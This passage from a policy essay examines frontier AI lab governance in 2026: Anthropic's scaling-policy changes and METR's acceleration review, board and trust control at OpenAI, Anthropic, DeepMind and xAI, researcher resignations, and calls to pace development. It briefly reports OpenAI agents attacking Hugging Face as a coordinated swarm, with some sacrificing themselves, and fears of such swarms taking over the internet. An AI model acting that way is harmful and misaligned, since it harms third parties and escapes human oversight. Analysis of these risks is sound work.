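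- report on all of this, with a review by at least one qualified outsider who has no stake in the company.

This is a substantial program, but the policy sets no deadline for the first four items, and none of them requires Anthropic to stop training while it works on them. In the other column, Anthropic recommends that any developer at this stage be able to make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and the developer's own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself.

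The consequences would have been stricter a year earlier. The 2025 versions of the policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with required safeguards attached, and Anthropic was still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to show that these were in place before continuing. Perhaps it could have done so, but the 2026 policy does not require it to.

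It is also unclear whether the November decision triggers even the remaining promises to delay. Those apply only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and according to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Did Anthropic understate the acceleration?

METR, the nonprofit that also investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, had criticized Anthropic's risk reports before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

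METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

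A difference of 0.03 is scientifically meaningless, and Anthropic's public wording was literally true, but it was still misleading because readers who knew the threshold was two would have assumed the estimate was further from it. In Anthropic's defense, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not crossed the threshold by July.

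METR also measured the acceleration, using internal records and interviews from August 12 to October 29. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Test scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October, but one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

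Employees felt a much greater effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. An experiment that takes an hour to program instead of two days may still have to wait for computers or fail.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* the day before Anthropic disclosed its own decision. He considered the finding unsurprising because the laboratories had been saying much the same.

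Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

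This is the restraint in publishing that Anthropic described in 2023. The company can therefore keep both that practice and its promise of openness about risk only by relying on reviewers like METR, who see the evidence but cannot show it to anyone. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the evidence and publish unwelcome conclusions, but it also decided what METR could reveal.

### What did the Pentagon dispute cost?

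Anthropic has accepted a commercial loss over a principle at least once. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, so it did not object to military work in general. In later negotiations it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors on Pentagon work.

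The government relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued presence in its systems a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. No later ruling is known as of December 2026.

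The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $200 million was roughly one day's revenue by then. Losing contractors' business could cost much more, and few companies would choose a long fight with their own government. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for some principles, but weaker evidence about a pause, which would put the whole business at risk rather than one customer.

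### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics have a strong case that Anthropic has sped up the AI race. Its founders helped show that larger models work better, and OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumor about an Anthropic product. Anthropic now competes to build the best model and secure the most computing power. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also read the October prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. By his reading, the company would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry did.

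Mowshowitz is a critic summarizing a long legal document, but METR's findings support the same conclusion. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, its rivals have to hurry to keep up. OpenAI and Google would probably be automating their research anyway, as a defender could argue, but not necessarily as quickly.

Anthropic's defenders argue that its research and example have made other laboratories safer. The best evidence is its scaling policy. OpenAI published its preparedness framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. California now requires large developers to have one. But METR's founders had also been promoting such policies, and the British government had asked companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so other laboratories might have adopted frameworks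 without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

Anthropic's research is harder to assess. Rivals can use the methods the company publishes for examining and testing models, but laboratories often borrow from each other and seldom record why they adopted a technique.

The Pentagon dispute is a clearer test of whether other laboratories follow Anthropic's example, because they faced much the same choice. OpenAI, xAI and Google all signed agreements with the Pentagon despite Anthropic's refusal. Although they had copied a policy that took little effort to write, they did not copy a decision that lost Anthropic a customer. The pause would have been a far greater sacrifice than either, and after February 2026 Anthropic no longer required even itself to pause.

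## Who can now overrule a laboratory's management?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because its board had the power to change the policy. Such promises are harder to drop if someone other than the managers can enforce them. A charity can replace OpenAI's directors, and outside trustees choose most of Anthropic's board. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to companies whose founders hold most of the votes.

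| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation | Trustees choose four of seven; the founders' special share decides the other three | Alphabet's shareholders, chiefly Larry Page and Sergey Brin | SpaceX's shareholders, chiefly Elon Musk |
| Who, besides management, can stop a release? | The foundation's safety committee; the company's board | The board | Alphabet's board | SpaceX's board |
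| What must directors consider? | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance of profit and public benefit | A balance of profit and public benefit | The interests of the company and its shareholders | The interests of the company and its shareholders |
| Who can sue? | Two attorneys general; large shareholders | Shareholders above a fairly low threshold | Shareholders | Shareholders, perhaps only very large ones |

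### How did OpenAI's restructuring plan change?

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's authority over the company that builds the models. The nonprofit would have received shares and used the money from them for charitable work. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Rosie Campbell, asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit people. The same month the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former employees and Geoffrey Hinton, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan.

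The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power that the critics lacked. California's supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

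In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI also mentioned its talks with them and advice from civic leaders. It is unclear how much the former employees contributed, but the final terms partly address Not For Private Gain's complaint that the company's directors need not put the charitable mission first. The terms require them to do so on safety and security.

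### What did OpenAI agree to?

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company, the foundation held 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The OpenAI foundation's special Class N shares, not these percentages, give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but neither attorney general described that power as exclusive, so other shareholders may be able to remove them too.

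OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to get the foundation's written consent before it changes its mission or sells the business. The company also needs consent to create new shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some acquisitions. This could matter soon, because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member.

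When the company's directors deal with safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other matters, such as prices or advertising, they balance the two. The published terms do not specify who decides whether a dispute concerns safety or security. For example, an AI agent that sometimes spends a customer's money without asking could count as a safety problem or an ordinary defect.

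Bonta's office also gained some continuing oversight. The foundation must give it 21 days' notice before agreeing to a takeover, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. However, the attorney general cannot veto a change under the agreement and would still have to persuade a judge to stop it.

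The main weakness is that the two boards share most of their members. When the restructuring closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. OpenAI had a year to ensure that Kolter and at least one other director served only on the foundation's board.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told reporters that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). He overlooked that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but Altman's return four days later supports his larger point. The new terms give the foundation clearer powers than the old board had, but they don't ensure that employees would stay if the foundation used those powers.

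### What changed for Microsoft?

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit board alone could decide that the company had built AGI, which would have put that technology outside Microsoft's license. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, subject to safety conditions. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

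A panel is probably a fairer judge than a board that could gain billions of dollars by announcing AGI. But the old clause let the board keep a dangerous technology from OpenAI's largest investor, and the board has lost sole control of that power. It is also unclear whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI's safety committee had stopped. Microsoft might try to, given its early release of GPT-4 in India.

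### How does Anthropic's trust work?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a single share, called Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to fill all four seats since February 2026. One of those seats requires an additional approval, so the trustees may be able to fill only three on their own.

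Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the four people in office in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
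- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The trust's fifth seat was empty. The trustees are experienced and independent, but none has made a career of AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, an early trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees may be good at spotting conflicts of interest but less able to tell whether a model is dangerous without help from the staff who built it.

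The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a chain in which the trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide how to build and release Claude. Trustees can also give advice and request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Who controls Anthropic after its public offering?

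Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers gained almost no control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Holders of ordinary shares split the other 49.9 percent, so on those matters the public shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

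The founders can direct the votes of their special share only if a majority of them agree, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. Otherwise, it votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth from Anthropic, but they could do so and keep control because the special share's votes do not depend on how much stock they own.

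Anthropic's largest outside investors have no general vote. Just after the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, both in nonvoting shares. Google owns part of DeepMind's competitor but cannot vote on who runs it. Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through contracts that set the conditions under which it can draw financing. As Zinner points out, those terms do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

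Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board at a time, which would slow a hostile takeover but make it harder to remove bad directors.

### Can shareholders abolish the trust?

Anthropic introduced the trust as an experiment and said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

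The certificate of incorporation in force before the offering did not contain this mechanism. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that the certificate allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, and inferred that the way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, likewise reported that the trust could block important company decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed.

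Anthropic's October filing described another class of shares, Class E, which gives employees other than the founders a vote only on certain limited matters (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's independence from the founders depends largely on the employees. They might defend it out of principle, but many own stock and would lose money if directors chosen by the trustees held back a profitable model. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees, who also owned stock, sided with the chief executive.

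### How much does public benefit status add?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of their mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, but he offered so much more than it was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered factors other than the price.

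The law does much less to force directors to put the public first. They have to balance several interests, and a court will usually accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person could approve of it. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over that balance. They must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, about 22,500 shares would be enough. But shareholders have little reason to sue directors for putting profit ahead of the public.

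Anthropic publishes its own assessment of whether it benefits humanity. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary by the trust. That is more than the law requires, but Anthropic chose the goals and wrote most of the assessment.

xAI's history shows how easily a company can give up the status. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which meant that an outsider had to assess its effect on society every year and that xAI had to publish a report (The Decoder). xAI ended that status in May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company made no announcement.

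### Who is in charge at xAI and Google DeepMind?

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, while planning a public offering that would value SpaceX at more than $1 trillion (Berg, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, 2026). xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), so the sale gave it a richer parent. By July, xAI was no longer a separate legal entity and had become a unit called SpaceXAI (dev.ua, *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI*, 2026).

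xAI therefore no longer has a board of its own. SpaceX's directors supervise it along with rockets and satellites, and Musk, the chief executive, controls most of the votes that elect them. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman refused to let Musk have this kind of control over OpenAI. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas allows a listed company to require that shareholders own up to 3 percent of its stock before they sue its directors on its behalf. If SpaceX uses that rule, the shareholders would need about $30 billion of stock at a valuation of $1 trillion.

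Google DeepMind is also a unit of a larger company. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so Page, whose control of AI Musk feared in 2013, still shares the final say. DeepMind proposed an independent board that would have given outsiders a vote, but Google refused.

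Google relies on internal review. DeepMind has a council that reviews projects for safety and responsibility. Its safety framework also requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous abilities before general release. Google has not publicly guaranteed either body's independence. Its managers can presumably change both bodies' members and powers, as they changed the company's principles on weapons in 2025.

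### What if a safety committee wants to delay a profitable model?

Suppose each laboratory has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars in its first three months. A safety committee thinks the model might help people attack power grids and wants those three months for more tests. The chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are good enough and refuses to wait.

At xAI, Musk would probably have the final say over a release. SpaceX has no publicly known safety committee with the power to stop one. Its board could order Musk to delay the release or dismiss him, but he could use his votes to replace the directors. Shareholders who sued would have to argue that the release harmed SpaceX, not that it endangered the public.

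Google's internal reviewers could take their objection to Kavukcuoglu and then to Pichai. If Pichai refused, only Alphabet's board could overrule him, and the reviewers have no publicly known right to appeal to it. A director who heard about the dispute might worry about lawsuits and Google's reputation, which are legitimate concerns for shareholders. If the directors disagreed with the founders, Page and Brin, the founders could replace them at the next election.

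Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both. The committee has no publicly known power to halt a release by itself, so it would need the full board. If all four of the trust's directors wanted to delay a release, they could outvote the other three and either order Amodei to delay it or dismiss him.

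The vote might be closer in practice. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to loops. The six remaining directors could have split three to three on whether to overrule Amodei, and under the certificate then in force he would have broken the tie as chief executive. It is unclear whether that rule survived the public offering.

The trustees could not order the delay themselves, but they could respond by filling the empty seat or replacing a director who had sided with Amodei. If the founders and employees thought the trustees had gone too far, they might be able to curb the trust, though the votes and time needed are uncertain. Anthropic would also be under financial pressure, since about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. A shareholder could sue, but the directors could defend either decision as a reasonable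 balance.

OpenAI's committee has the clearest authority of the four. It can halt a release itself, without persuading Altman or the company's board. If Altman went ahead anyway, the foundation could enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss him.

The committee is part of the foundation's board, where Altman sits with directors who also serve the company. If most of them agreed with him, they could presumably reduce the committee's authority or change its members. The agreement with California requires only advance notice of a material change to that authority. California's attorney general could then go to court, and Delaware's could act on behalf of the foundation's beneficiaries.

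A lawsuit might come too late. The agreement does not require OpenAI to tell California when a chief executive ignores the safety committee, unless the foundation also plans to change the committee's powers. Kolter could alert the state, but if he did not, the state's lawyers might not learn of the dispute until millions of people were using the model.

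## Should worried researchers stay, leave or ask governments to slow everyone down?

A laboratory's employees can refuse to build a model no matter what its directors decide. Researchers who fear a catastrophe have argued for staying, for leaving, and for asking governments to slow every laboratory down, and these positions rest on different premises.

| Position | What has to be true | What would undermine it |
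|---|---|---|
| Stay | Insiders can make models safer or change decisions, and their replacements would do less | Managers overrule them whenever safety costs time, while their presence reassures recruits and the public |
| Leave | The company can't easily replace them, or people listen to someone who has given up the job | Less worried people take their places, and the public soon forgets |
| Ask for outside limits | A laboratory that slows down alone will be overtaken, and governments can write and enforce good rules in time | Companies shape the rules to suit themselves, or foreign rivals ignore them |

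One person can do all three. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, took a job at Anthropic, and in 2026 signed a letter asking for government help to control the pace of AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

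*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic's founders had used much the same reasoning to justify starting the company.

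Coxon's main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He expected this to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He thought the companies' safety research was inadequate in the face of the pressure its researchers worked under, though he did not call it fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work.

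Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was responding to the suspicion, which people often have, that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Leaving when he did is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though weaker evidence that he was right, since a pretraining researcher knows how fast models improve but is not necessarily an expert on controlling them.

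Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Its reporter was weary of "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic said publicly that he was right about the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he judged the risk from current models to be low, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*.

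Hubinger's figure is far above the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 for the next hundred years. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, gave an estimate similar to Hubinger's that month. Both estimates come from people who work on the problem every day, but nobody has a method for calculating such a number, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose that work.

Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, had posted in a personal capacity that worry about extinction rises with seniority. Marks thought the work continues anyway because of commercial pressure and distrust of rivals. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

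Anthropic is not known to have answered Coxon directly. Shortly before he resigned, the company had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). Coxon complained that safety and speed are always in tension at a company that is trying to win.

### Should safety researchers leave too?

A month later, Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow Coxon. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Transformer, October 8, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his own research might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning and asked employees to consider whether they were doing the same.

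Bengio argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their companies mainly wanted them to make the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thought neither country nor any of the companies was ready to build such AI safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate it in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

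He conceded that people inside a laboratory have far more information and resources than the public, and the best reply to him begins there. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure took some labor, however little, away from the race. Bengio was appealing to people who work on making models safer. If they all left, the company would have the same computers and fewer people looking for faults in its models. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan also carried more weight because he was still there and would have known about one.

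Bengio could answer that safety research often improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. This answer is stronger for a researcher who makes a model more obedient, which helps to sell it, than for one who tests whether the model can escape its sandbox, which may delay a release.

Dario Amodei offers a more ambitious argument for staying, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice had attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

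Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the recruiting trick but suspected that some candidates name a safety practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection was that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race toward better practices, which he thinks is a bad trade if the best practices are still far too weak. The public evidence for the recruiting effect comes mostly from Amodei himself, and the effect was not strong enough to make other laboratories refuse the Pentagon's terms.

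Employees have a lot of power when they act together. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which helped reverse within days the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers left one at a time in 2024, and the company carried on. No large group of employees has yet threatened to leave a laboratory unless it slows down, and appealing to each reader's conscience doesn't organize such a group.

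Bengio has an interest in the advice he gives, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he planned to raise billions more. He therefore accepts part of the founders' original argument, that careful people should build the technology. He thinks LawZero can be trusted because it has no shareholders. OpenAI also had no shareholders in 2015, but it later sought investors.

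### What did "Pacing the Frontier" ask for?

Many employees who stayed wanted governments to act. On July 28, 2026, staff at several laboratories published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that the world might need to "buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down by itself.

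Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to build the engineering and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

An early version of the website showed 1,171 signatures, and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. The first twenty people listed worked for six organizations.

| Employer | Signatories among the first twenty | Examples |
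|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jan Leike |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 4 | Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| OpenAI | 3 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| OpenAI Foundation | 1 | Wojciech Zaremba |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder |

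These signers are mostly famous or senior, so their employers may not be typical of the whole list. But their presence makes the statement very different from the 2024 letter on the right to warn, in which every signer who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. Amodei signed this statement as chief executive, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

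This may explain why the request was so mild. In July, the signers asked only for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it. They named no safe speed and no event that should trigger a slowdown, and their employers promised nothing. Schulman wrote in a personal comment that he would also like laboratories to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

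The tools are still worth having, because a slowdown needs some way to catch cheating. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used for automated research, each would want to be able to detect a secret data center in the other country. Engineers can't invent and test ways to do that at short notice.

### The chief executives' call for a slowdown

OpenAI endorsed the July statement as a company but placed the need for it "at some point in the future", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Less than seven weeks later, Amodei decided that the need was immediate. On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

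Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group, with some sacrificing themselves so that others could succeed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

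He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult.
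3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments**, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

When Musk and others asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. In his view, the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He now thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can see what goes wrong in current models. That is a reasonable point about research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write the laws he wants now.

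Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. Later that month, Amodei and Altman spoke at the United Nations Security Council alongside Bengio, who noted that their speeches were very similar to his own. He complained afterwards that their companies' conduct did not match the speeches, and wrote that their actions were "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice".

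### What did Amodei propose in November?

In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps develop the next one, and a government power to block training or releases.

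The wait is the most original part. A fixed delay does little when a laboratory needs a year to produce each model, but it matters more as development gets faster. If every new model must wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, there can be at most about four such generations a year, however good the models become at research. With a 60-day wait, the limit is about six. But the rule does not limit how much better each generation can be, and a laboratory could keep using its older models during the wait.

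Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. That would allow about 26 generations a year, so it would restrain only an extremely fast process.

Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes Amodei's belief hard to assess from outside. He may be relying on research that has yet to succeed.

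### How much will one company slow down alone?

The case for outside limits depends on the assumption that a laboratory can't slow down much by itself. In a comment on Amodei's first essay, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider debate the world lacks. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, which provides a partial test of this assumption.

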